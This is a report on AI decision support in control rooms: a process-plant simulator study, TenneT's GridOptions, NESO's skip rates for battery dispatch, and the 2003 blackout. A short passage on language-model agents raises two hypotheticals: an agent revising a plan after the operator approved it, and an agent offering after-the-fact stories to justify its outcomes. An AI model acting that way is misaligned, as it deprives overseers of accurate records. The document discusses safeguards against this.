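| Disturbance | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Correction, without AI | Correction, with AI |
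| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group was faster throughout. The difference in first actions was statistically significant for the pressure and nitrogen faults, but the difference in corrections was significant only for the nitrogen fault. None of the differences was significant for the temperature disturbance, the hardest of the three.

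Part of the gain comes from earlier warning. The software could identify a fault before an alarm sounded, while the other group had to wait for the alarm. Showing the diagnosis earlier, without recommending any action, might have saved some of the same time.

Speed also didn't lead to better outcomes for the plant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment further and found that consequences such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor were about equally severe in both groups. When a flood of alarms accompanied the temperature fault, the AI group's accuracy fell and their task load rose, so the decision support seems to have helped least when operators were busiest.

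The effect on workload is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but the overall workload index didn't differ significantly between the groups, and only one of its six components, frustration, was significantly lower with the AI. If the components were independent and the AI had no effect, at least one of the six would still be significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. The AI group's heart rates were also somewhat lower, but that result was borderline.

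The AI group seemed to have less situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The groups rated their own awareness about equally, but when researchers questioned them during the task, the AI group scored lower on monitoring and on explaining the effects of their actions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the AI group relied too much on the recommendations, and that the others learned more about the fault by working through a procedure.

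This may well be right, but the two groups didn't get quite the same questions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list them in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. For example, the researchers asked the other group which alarm needed checking first, but asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about. They also questioned the AI group earlier, in some cases in the second minute. A lower score could therefore partly reflect differences in the questions and their timing.

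### When advice and procedures seem to conflict

The wider experiment split 92 participants into four groups, which used paper procedures, better-sorted alarms, on-screen procedures or AI support. Amazu and colleagues found that many people in the AI group preferred the procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others did not notice a suggestion or skipped one of its steps.

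Some participants tried to follow the procedure and the AI's instructions at once. The AI shortened the steps, so the two sometimes seemed to contradict each other, and participants then stopped using the AI. In a real plant, an operator who follows the approved procedure in that situation has a good defence, and a stronger one than the engineers who approved both sources without checking how they fit together.

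Ordinary screen design caused trouble too. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators judge the situation first and look at the AI's suggestion only if they want it. That would probably protect their understanding, but it would give up some of the speed that was the AI's clearest benefit. Since the influence diagram already predicts ten minutes ahead, the software could hold back its suggestion when there is plenty of time and show it at once when the tank is minutes from damage, though nobody has tested this.

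### Expert users and simulator participants

TenneT's operators know their grid and will have to use the tool, so if they find it usable, that is good evidence that it fits their work. Students could not provide that evidence, however many took part. But TenneT can't cause an overload to see how its operators cope, and it has no second group of senior operators working without the tool for comparison.

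The simulator allowed a comparison under identical faults, including ones too dangerous to stage in a real plant. But the participants were students with an hour of training and nothing at stake. An experienced operator might recognise a failed valve without help, which would shrink the AI's advantage, or might know the procedures so well that the AI would be a distraction. In the case studies that Abbas and colleagues selected, participants who knew more about the industry tended to prefer the procedures, though six people are too few to establish a pattern.

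Neither study tested whether people catch bad advice. In the simulator, the researchers treated the AI's control values as optimal and counted departures from them as errors. Both studies are therefore poor evidence about automation bias, because following the software was always reasonable. The obvious next study would put experienced operators in a simulator and make some of the advice wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to use alarms, plant readings and clicks to predict which participants would fail during the alarm flood, and report an accuracy of 95.8%. They identified the warning sign by checking the model's output for participants they already knew had failed, so the accuracy may be lower for new people. They suggest that the software could use such predictions to warn the operator or a supervisor, or to ask permission to take over. An operator who refuses permission and then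 fails would be easy to blame, so a company should know how often the predictions are wrong before it records refusals.

### From assistance to joint work

GridOptions currently gives operators information but accepts no input from them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose framework comes from the European research project AI4REALNET, distinguish full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control. In joint decision-making, both the operator and the software can observe, decide and act, so each must be able to track the other's actions. The researchers place GridOptions in the assistance mode and say that TenneT should explore more advanced modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. It doesn't yet estimate its own uncertainty, and operators can't enter their own plan to compare it with the software's. The researchers also suggest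 an alert when the tool recommends an action that operators haven't seen before, which would help those who skip the drawings.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, have designed a version with two-way communication. They watched operators at work in two sessions and found that the right kind of cooperation depends on the time available:

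| When | What the operator does | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A day ahead | Picks weather forecasts that disagree | Finds strategies for each and tests them against the other forecasts |
| During the day | Fixes the setting of one substation and asks for the next step | Builds a plan in stages and warns if it stops working |
| Real time | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | Quickly calculates options, from which the operator picks one |

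The design would let operators use what they know, an opportunity Tmall's buyers may have lost along with the power to change orders. An operator who hears about work at a substation could hold that substation's setting fixed and let the software plan around it. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis on the same idea, lists protecting human agency among the challenges. The design is still a prototype that nobody has tested in operation.

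It would also change what operators are responsible for. At present they choose from a list that others prepared. If they limit the search to one region and the only good solution lies outside it, their instruction contributes to the result. An investigator would then need a record of what the operator asked for as well as which plan they chose.

Software agents based on language models could take over more of this work. An agent observes the grid, reasons about it, acts by running other software or issuing commands, and repeats the cycle with the results in its memory. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of power systems, robots and vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks, found inadequate human oversight in all four fields. It warns that errors can accumulate over many steps and that some actions can't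 be undone. The evaluation of GridOptions broke an operator's work with the tool into 20 steps. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, it would complete all 20 correctly only 82% of the time.

Checks along the way can improve those odds. An agent for congestion could run each plan through the same grid simulation that GridOptions uses, and the operator could look at the resulting line loadings instead of relying on the agent's account of why the plan is safe. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations that people can test from stories that justify an outcome after the fact. They also call for tamper-evident logs, records of every change to the agent's rules and memory, and a clear way for people to override the agent. If the agent can revise a plan after the operator has approved it, the log also has to show which version the operator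 saw.

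## Britain's electricity balancing and the batteries passed over

TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions didn't test whether operators chose good plans. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, publishes data, usually by the next working day, that compare its control room's choices with the cheapest ones available. It does so because battery owners complained that its engineers kept choosing more expensive power stations. NESO calls it a skip when the control room uses a more expensive unit although a cheaper one was available.

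### How the control room balances the grid

NESO balances the grid, as Swissgrid does, and buys many of the adjustments in a market called the Balancing Mechanism. For each half-hour, owners of power stations and batteries name a price for supplying more electricity (an offer) or less (a bid). A battery can also bid to charge. Engineers accept the bids and offers they need and instruct those power stations and batteries. Consumers ultimately pay for this, and NESO's *Skip rates* puts balancing charges at about 3.4% of an average household's electricity bill in 2024/25.

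The control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to its director of system operations, Dyke, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. That is an average of between four and five a minute. When engineers had to instruct units one by one, large units were more convenient, because one instruction to a 400 MW gas plant has the same effect as eight instructions to 50 MW batteries.

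The Open Balancing Platform, which NESO's predecessor launched in December 2023, removed much of this difficulty. Current's *New ESO platform launches to optimise network balancing* (2023) describes how the platform's optimiser gives engineers pre-selected lists of units that can meet a need. An engineer can then send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347% and the energy involved by 425%. After a relaunch of the bulk-instruction function, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*, the control room's use of a battery no longer depended on its size and depended more on its price.

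In 2025 engineers used the platform to instruct only batteries and small units. For larger plants they still used older systems, which also gave them optimised advice. The platform is advisory because the engineer decides whether to send its list of instructions, but when the list contains hundreds of them, it is only formally advisory.

Engineers also use judgement about timing and risk. NESO's *Skip Rate Forum* (2025), slides for the industry, explains that many units change their output on the half-hour, when prices change. Engineers give instructions beforehand to soften the jump, without knowing exactly how large it will be. If the frequency moves unexpectedly, they prefer units that respond quickly, even expensive ones. They may also pay a plant's high price for a few minutes so that it is already running when its price falls at the half-hour. In March 2025, skipped volume was up to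 15% higher around the half-hour.

Software can also skip a unit without anyone deciding to. Optimisers of this kind usually have a time limit, after which they return the best solution found so far. A longer search might have found a cheaper solution that used different units. NESO's project report *Dispatch Decision Intelligence* (2025) describes a basic method for identifying units that an optimiser left out because it ran out of time. The project also developed automatic explanations of why an optimiser picked a particular unit.

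### Calculating the skip rate

The official calculation, in NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024), covers five minutes at a time. It adds up the offers that engineers accepted, then finds the cheapest available offers that would have supplied the same amount. Those offers are "in merit". The formula is

skip rate = volume in merit but not accepted ÷ total volume accepted.

Bids have a separate calculation of the same kind.

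Suppose NESO needs another 100 MW. A battery offers 60 MW at £80 per megawatt-hour, a hydroelectric plant offers 40 MW at £85, and a gas plant offers 100 MW at £95. Together, the battery and hydroelectric plant would cost £8,200 an hour. If an engineer uses only the gas plant, NESO pays £9,500 an hour and the engineer skips all 100 MW of the cheapest supply.

Suppose the battery is behind a network bottleneck, so its extra power would overload a line. The cheapest remaining option is then 40 MW from the hydro plant and 60 MW from the gas plant, at £9,100. If the hydro plant also has to stand by to correct the grid's frequency, only the gas plant is left.

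| What the engineer could use | Skipped | Skip rate | Extra cost of using gas alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery, hydro and gas | 100 MW | 100% | £1,300 an hour |
| Hydro and gas | 40 MW | 40% | £400 an hour |
| Gas only | 0 MW | 0% | £0 |

The engineer gives the same instruction in all three cases, so the result depends heavily on which units the method excludes as unavailable. It excludes offers from wind farms, which can't generate more than the wind allows, and idle units that need more than half an hour's notice. It also excludes instructions that would overload a line or reverse an earlier instruction. NESO later added an exclusion for units that provide frequency response.

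The result also depends on what the denominator includes. If engineers had also accepted 400 MW elsewhere to relieve overloaded lines, NESO's main measure, the post-system-action rate, would exclude those 400 MW and stay at 100% in the first case. A second measure would include them and give 100/500, or 20%.

NESO also publishes two skip rates for each technology. For batteries, one divides the skipped battery volume by the battery volume in merit, which gives 100% in the first case. The other divides it by the volume in merit across all technologies, which gives 60%. For battery offers in January 2025, the two methods gave 45% and 8%, so a skip rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

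A skip is also different from an override, because the skip rate compares NESO's instructions with the order of prices, not with the software's advice. An engineer can cause a skip by following the optimiser or avoid one by overruling it. NESO's (2025) guide to the datasets lists prices, volumes and exclusions for individual units, but no record of what the software advised, so outsiders can't calculate adherence to that advice from these data.

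### From an open letter to public data

In late July 2023, the Electricity Storage Network, a trade body with 80 members, wrote an open letter to National Grid, which then ran the system. Its main complaint, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023), was an average skip rate of 80% for large batteries between November 2022 and May 2023. The network put the cost to consumers at around £150 million and blamed outdated IT and manual processes in the control room. Modo Energy, a research company, put the skip rate for 2023 at 91%.

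These figures aren't comparable with today's, and NESO lacks the historical data to recalculate them. But the letter was probably right about the cause, because battery size stopped mattering once engineers could instruct small units in bulk.

Battery developers sent a second open letter of complaint in 2024. NESO has since acknowledged that skip rates were too high and that it had not explained its decisions enough. It asked the consultancy LCP Delta to design a measure of skip rates and began publishing the results in December 2024.

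NESO also estimated that skips cost £26.56 million from January to September 2025, a total that LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reproduced. The breakdown does not show gas simply displacing batteries. Compared with strict price order, pumped-storage hydro plants received £15.6 million more, while combined-cycle gas plants, the main large type, received £11.2 million less. Other gas plants gained about £5.5 million. Batteries earned £6.5 million less from offers. They also paid NESO £8.4 million less for bids, but probably because NESO accepted fewer of them, which left batteries with fewer chances to charge cheaply.

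The total is probably too high for the actions it covers, because it assumes engineers knew in advance how much energy they would need and does not account for how much charge each battery had left. But it also leaves out skips among actions that relieve overloaded lines.

### The fall since January 2025

The skip rate for all technologies fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. The average for the year was 39% (Modo Energy, *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event*, 2026), so much of the fall came late. *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, February 2026) set a target of 30% on average for January to June. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) reports monthly rates of 29% to 31% up to May, compared with 38% to 43% a year earlier.

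The rate can't reach zero under the current method. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026) puts the lowest achievable rate at about 21%, based on current understanding. If that is right, NESO cut the avoidable part of the rate by about half in 2025.

Dyke credits many small improvements to data, systems and working methods rather than any single change. NESO also assigned an engineer to battery dispatch around the clock and gave the control room a tool that shows when skips occur. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the fall came from the optimiser and how much from engineers paying more attention to batteries.

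### Two views of how batteries are doing

ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that the skip rate for batteries alone fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. But in September, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reported that batteries had offered more than twice as much energy in June to August as in the previous summer, while NESO had accepted almost exactly the same amount in both periods.

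Both can be true, because the skip rate counts only offers that were cheap enough to be in merit. These invented figures show how the skip rate could improve while NESO accepts a smaller share of what batteries offer:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery energy offered | 100 | 200 |
| Battery energy in merit | 20 | 16 |
| Battery energy accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Skip rate | 50% | 37.5% |
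| Share of offered energy accepted | 10% | 5% |

The real figures also cover different months, with only June in common, and Modo Energy's comparison leaves out bids. Kirk Wilson and colleagues planned to use new data on batteries' available energy in the skip calculation from 25 June, so rates before and after that date may not be comparable.

The skip rate is the fairer measure of the control room, since engineers have no duty to accept an offer that is too expensive. An investor may care more about Modo Energy's comparison. Gas prices were about 50% higher than in either of the previous two summers, which should have made batteries more competitive. But charging also became more expensive, partly because hours with negative prices fell from 54 to 28, and owners may have raised their offers in response. Judging whether engineers passed over good offers would require knowing how much of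 the extra volume was in merit.

### Engineers set the limits and the optimiser chooses

NESO planned to change how engineers and the optimiser divide the work behind network bottlenecks from April 2026. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, engineers would set the limit on the flow, and the optimiser would then search for the cheapest way to stay within it, given prices and what each unit can do over time. The aim was to reduce manual instructions and skips.

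In the earlier example, an engineer might judge that the line can carry another 20 MW from the battery's area. The optimiser would then use 20 MW from the battery, 40 MW from the hydro plant and 40 MW from the gas plant, at £8,800 an hour, which is £300 less than without the battery.

The engineers' main influence then comes from the limits they set, as with Google's cooling system. An engineer who cautiously sets this one at zero costs consumers £300 an hour. But if the skip calculation uses the same limit, the battery counts as unavailable and the data show no skip. NESO should review how often engineers set limits well below what the lines could safely carry, because a low skip rate wouldn't reveal this practice.

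A second change is the National Dispatch Optimiser, which NESO describes as giving advice for the whole system every five minutes, taking account of bottlenecks and frequency response together. The plan was to run it beside the older optimisers for about three months from January 2026. Running them together is a sensible precaution because engineers can compare their advice before relying on the new one.

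The third change, an amendment to the Grid Code (the technical rules for everyone connected to the grid), requires owners to report how much energy their batteries can deliver or absorb. They had until 5 November 2026 to comply. Previously, engineers couldn't see how much energy a battery had left, so they used a rule of thumb that capped instructions at 15 minutes, later 30. If a battery runs out during an instruction, its owner may now have to explain the reported figure.

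### When the cheapest battery costs more

Following strict price order can also raise costs. Suppose a battery in windy Scotland plans to sell 50 MWh while the lines to England are full. NESO can pay the battery £20 per megawatt-hour to hold back, or pay a wind farm £60 per megawatt-hour to produce less. The battery looks cheaper, at £1,000 rather than £3,000. But the battery still has its energy and can offer it again in the next half-hour, when NESO has to pay it again to hold back. After four rounds, NESO has paid £4,000. Paying the wind farm once would have cost £3,000, and the battery would have discharged and had nothing left to sell.

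NESO calls this repetitive re-trading. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate its extra cost in 2025 at between £58.2 million and £97.9 million, and describe the owners' behaviour as rational rather than malicious. That exceeds the estimated £26.56 million cost of skips over nine months, although the two estimates cover different kinds of action. Some engineers already avoid the loop by passing over the battery, which counts as a skip, but control-room decisions have been inconsistent.

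NESO's *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026) sets out a newer measure for bottlenecks, but it doesn't solve this problem. The measure compares prices among units behind the same bottleneck. In the paper's main example, engineers accept 9 MWh of bids and miss 2 MWh of cheaper ones, a skip rate of 22%. The measure still treats each five-minute period separately, so if an engineer ended the loop by paying the wind farm, that would count as a skip. It also treats every unit behind a bottleneck as equally effective at relieving it.

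One short-term option is to change NESO's rules so that engineers turn down generation before storage behind these bottlenecks. A consultation on the shortlisted options closed on 26 November 2026. The change could reduce battery owners' income and wouldn't fully solve the problem. But it would move the decision from the engineer on shift to the people who approve the rule, and battery owners would know what to expect.

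### Who has to explain a skip

The data make NESO more accountable as an organisation. A battery's owner can see when the control room skipped it and, since February 2026, which units engineers accepted instead. The owner can then ask NESO a specific question or raise the case with the energy regulator, Ofgem.

The data are much less informative about individual engineers. A program assigns the published reasons afterwards by applying the exclusion rules, for example that a unit needed too much notice. If an engineer holds a battery back because demand looks likely to jump, the data show a skip with no reason given, unless an exclusion also happens to apply. A note written by the engineer at the time would be better evidence, as it was for the retail buyers, but nobody can write four or five a minute. NESO could ask for notes only on large or repeated skips.

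There is also little reason to single out individual engineers. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, which tested 25 hypotheses about root causes, rates the effect of their decisions as weak, which generally means less than half a percentage point of the skip rate. It finds strong effects from reserve contracts, frequency response and the division of the country into zones, and moderate effects from both the Open Balancing Platform and the older optimised advice. Difficult grid conditions have no measurable effect, which counts against the idea that engineers turn to familiar power stations under pressure.

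This suggests that the people who design the software and procedures have more to explain than the engineers on shift. But the evidence is limited. Comparing engineers can't reveal a habit they all share, and the analysis that combined many causes was inconclusive.

NESO also decides what to exclude from the calculation, so it can lower its skip rate without changing any instructions. Modo Energy (2025) estimated the battery volume skipped in January 2025 at between 56 and 213 gigawatt-hours, a range that probably reflects how many exclusions one accepts. NESO publishes its rates at successive stages of exclusion, so outsiders can see how much each stage removes.

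Outsiders can't check every exclusion, because NESO withholds data on the flows and limits behind network bottlenecks. The data are sensitive, and market rules restrict their release. In the example, the hydro plant's owner can confirm that it was cheaper than gas, but the battery's owner has to trust that the line was full. LCP Delta checked NESO's cost arithmetic but not the underlying data showing which units were available. An independent auditor with confidential access could examine a sample of these exclusions without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

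### Could the measure encourage unsafe choices?

A public skip rate shows the cost of caution but not its benefit. Suppose the engineer in the second case keeps the hydro plant in reserve before the evening peak, at an extra cost of £400 an hour. Having no reserve would cost £20,000 if a power station failed. Holding the plant back is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a failure in that hour is above 2%. At 3%, the engineer is right to hold it back, but in 97 hours out of 100 the data would show a skip and no failure to justify it. NESO's root-cause study found that keeping capacity free before the peak was linked to skips for some units.

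Several features of the system reduce the pressure on engineers. The method excludes some units that NESO keeps ready for emergencies, and the 30% target is nine percentage points above the estimated minimum of 21%. The target is also an average over six months. If every hour had the same volume, an hour at 100% instead of 30% would raise a month's rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so no engineer needs to take a risk to protect the average.

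NESO publishes security figures beside the skip rate, so readers can look for signs of trouble. For May 2026, NESO (2026) reported a combined skip rate of 30%, one moderate frequency deviation and no severe ones. But these deviations are too rare to reveal a small increase in risk, and NESO has not published an analysis of whether the target has made engineers less cautious. It could check whether engineers now hold less in reserve before the peak than they did in similar conditions in early 2025.

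The control-room tool that displays skips could put more pressure on engineers than the monthly average does, because they see it while deciding. NESO kept its analysis of individual engineers anonymous and should continue to do so, because an engineer who expected a personal skip rate to come up in an annual review would have a reason to use the hydro plant before the peak.

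## The 2003 North American blackout

On 14 August 2003, control-room failures contributed to a blackout that hit about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. It also identifies which organisations failed to do what.

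FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, used a GE energy management system that collected readings from the grid and raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, oversaw FirstEnergy's grid and many others. Its state estimator combined incomplete measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltages and flows. A second program then simulated the loss of important lines and power stations to find overloads that might follow.

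None of this software proposed an action, so it wasn't an optimiser. The case is still relevant because the operators relied on software to know when to act, as engineers who supervise an optimiser do. Those engineers have little reason to use an override if their screens wrongly show a healthy grid.

### The afternoon of 14 August

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a result with too large an error. An analyst stops its automatic runs, corrects the data and goes to lunch without restarting them |
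| 13:31 | A large generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), phones about a shared line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:40 | MISO discovers that the estimator isn't running, but can't get a valid result because its data omit a failed line in southern Ohio |
| 14:41–14:54 | The FirstEnergy server that runs the alarms fails, followed by its backup |
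| 15:05 | A first major FirstEnergy line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | FirstEnergy's IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again. FirstEnergy's operator still sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree |
| 15:35–15:36 | Two power stations, another FirstEnergy control centre and MISO phone about signs of trouble |
| 15:41 | The line that AEP had phoned about touches a tree again and disconnects for good |
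| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the IT staff that the computers aren't updating |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully working again |
| 16:06 | Another major line, now badly overloaded, disconnects. Lines and power stations across the region follow within minutes |

### An alarm system that failed silently

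The fault in GE's software was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at almost the same moment. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), both processes gained permission to change the same data at once. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed. The backup server then took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Such a backup protects against broken hardware, but not against an error in software that both servers run.

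The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, so operators could have searched the displays by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed. The search would have been slow, since screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds while both servers were down.

The IT staff learned of the server failures from automatic pages. After the restart they checked that the programs were running, but didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming through. An entry in one operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the task force couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

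### How many phone calls should it take?

The operator of the Perry nuclear plant phoned FirstEnergy three times in about ten minutes and said in the second call, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, so they looked for the cause outside their own grid.

Doubting the first call of the afternoon was reasonable. Suppose an operator initially thinks that all is 1,000 times more likely to be well than for the alarms to have failed and lines to be down. Suppose also that each outside report of trouble is 20 times as likely if the alarms have failed and lines are down as it is if all is well.

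| Independent reports | Odds that the alarms have failed | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

AEP's first two calls concerned the same event, so the second added little evidence. But by 15:36, AEP, two power stations and MISO had all reported something odd. An operator who knew of all these calls should have suspected the alarms while there was still half an hour to act. The starting odds also favoured working alarms too heavily, because the alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that such a failure was no surprise.

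FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared with one another what callers told them. One worked across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the company had no systematic briefing at shift changes.

### Would working alarms have prevented the blackout?

The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed could have averted the blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. It also said that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. With working alarms, operators would have known about the first failed line at 15:05, so the alarm defect probably mattered a great deal.

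Even if FirstEnergy's operators had seen every alarm, they could well have waited too long to act. The company had software to analyse what would happen if another line failed, but didn't use it routinely. Its operators had learned on the job, without simulator training for emergencies. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and had no automatic scheme for doing so when voltages fell.

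Tree trimming was a separate failure. The first line carried only 44% of its rated load, so it had not sagged from overheating; the tree had grown too tall. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle, and when the second line failed, a crew was working three spans away from the tree that the line touched. If the trees had been shorter, the alarm failure might have disrupted only the IT staff's work.

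A consultant's study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming was about average for the industry, and no national standard for it existed. Dayton Power and Light also lost a line to a tree that day, but this mattered only because it disrupted MISO's state estimator. FirstEnergy was therefore unlucky as well as careless, but average trimming is a weak defence for losing three major lines to trees in 36 minutes.

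### What the task force blamed on each organisation

The task force included responsibility in its definition of a cause. It looked for organisations "whose duties and responsibilities were to anticipate and prepare" for things that could go wrong. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), then a voluntary industry body, found seven violations of its rules.

| Organisation | Main failings | Violations |
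| --- | --- | --- |
| FirstEnergy | Overgrown trees, poor voltage planning, no reliable check on its monitoring tools, too little emergency training, no action after the first line failed | 4 |
| MISO | Outdated data in real-time monitoring, no warning to other coordinators | 2, and 1 shared with PJM |
| PJM, a neighbouring coordinator | No joint procedure with MISO for trouble near their boundary | 1 shared with MISO |
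| ECAR, the regional reliability council | No independent review of FirstEnergy's voltage limits | None |
| NERC | Ambiguous standards and no power to enforce them | Not applicable |
| GE | Not named in the four groups of causes | None |

FirstEnergy hadn't signed MISO's agreement with grid owners, so MISO lacked the formal authority a coordinator should have. The task force says MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to make its grid safe anyway. Perhaps it should have, but a utility that sees no alarms may well ignore an order from a coordinator with no clear right to give it.

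The task force mostly blamed organisations. It criticised FirstEnergy's operators for failing to act, but traced this to a lack of information, tools and training, for which their employer was responsible. So although the operators were closest to the failure, they didn't become a "moral crumple zone".

### Why GE received so little blame

Before the final report came out, GE Energy (2004) publicly denied that its software had caused the blackout and correctly pointed out that operators still had access to accurate information. But alarms are meant to spare operators from searching hundreds of readings for the one that has changed. Two months later, a GE manager told The Register that a "software coding error" had stopped the alarms.

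The manager also defended GE's testing. The software had run for more than three million hours without this fault appearing, and engineers needed about eight weeks to find it, partly by deliberately slowing the system down. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on designing robust software.

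If the fault appears about once in three million hours of operation, one utility can expect it roughly once in 340 years. But GE had more than 100 utilities as customers, and across 100 systems the same rate means a failure every three or four years. One event is far too little evidence to establish the rate, but a vendor with that many customers should expect rare faults to appear somewhere.

GE can therefore fairly say that it couldn't have predicted this particular bug, but an alarm system that could stop without any warning is harder to excuse. GE was in the best position to build a check into every customer's system, such as a test alarm sent every minute, with a separate warning if it doesn't appear. FirstEnergy could also have asked for one. The task force notes that such a check was possible and that FirstEnergy's system lacked it, but blames only FirstEnergy for this.

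FirstEnergy had also made no major revision to the system since 1998 and wasn't running the latest release. This was poor maintenance, but it probably didn't cause the alarm failure. GE found the bug only after the blackout and then sent a fix to every customer, which suggests that newer releases had it too.

FirstEnergy, the customer, also bore most of the responsibility for repair. ADTmag's *Don't Shoot the Developer* (2004) quotes an order that told FirstEnergy to install all necessary GE fixes and correct the alarm failure. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy did so and sped up its plans to replace the system. The task force recommended that vendors provide fixes promptly, but NERC's rules applied to companies that ran the grid. Any claim by FirstEnergy against GE would have depended on their contract, which may have limited GE's liability.

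### Reliability rules become law

The task force's first demand was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress provided for them in 2005, in section 215 of the Federal Power Act. According to NERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC in 2006 as the body responsible for the rules, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. Robb (2026) testified to Congress that NERC now develops and enforces these standards, monitors the grid and trains personnel, under FERC's oversight.

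Several of the standards address failures from 2003 directly:

| Failure in 2003 | Current requirement |
| --- | --- |
| FirstEnergy's alarms stopped silently | A separate monitor must notify operators if alarm processing fails |
| FirstEnergy didn't analyse the next possible failure | Grid operators must assess existing and potential conditions at least every 30 minutes |
| MISO lacked clear authority | Companies must follow a coordinator's instructions, with exceptions such as safety |
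| MISO's analyst left the state estimator switched off | Operators have the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring tools |
| FirstEnergy's operators lacked emergency training | Control rooms need certified operators, and companies must train them |
| Trees touched major lines | Utilities must keep minimum distances between trees and major lines |

These rules are much clearer than the old ones, but they wouldn't have guaranteed a different result. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so an assessment every half-hour could have come too late.

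Operators who have the authority to act also need protection when they use it. FirstEnergy's operators already had the authority to disconnect customers in an emergency. At the ratio of people to megawatts in the actual blackout, disconnecting 1,500 megawatts would have cut off about 1.2 million people. If the disconnection had worked, nobody would have seen the larger blackout it prevented, and the operator might have looked reckless. The task force therefore recommended that lawmakers protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines.

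The standards apply to the companies that own, operate or use the grid, but not directly to their software vendors. A utility whose alarm monitor fails because of a vendor's error must still answer to NERC.

### What NERC says about AI in control rooms

Grid companies now want software that advises operators as well as alerting them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says machine learning can give operators recommendations in real time. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) notes that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms, then presents generative AI as the next technology for control rooms. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to support operators.

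NERC has spoken favourably of AI, but only in general terms. It told the Energy Department that AI can support grid operations and planning, and that it would monitor risks such as cyberattacks, according to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*. NERC also has a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which utilities can use as guidance but don't have to follow. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper links interest in these tools to the growing complexity of the grid.

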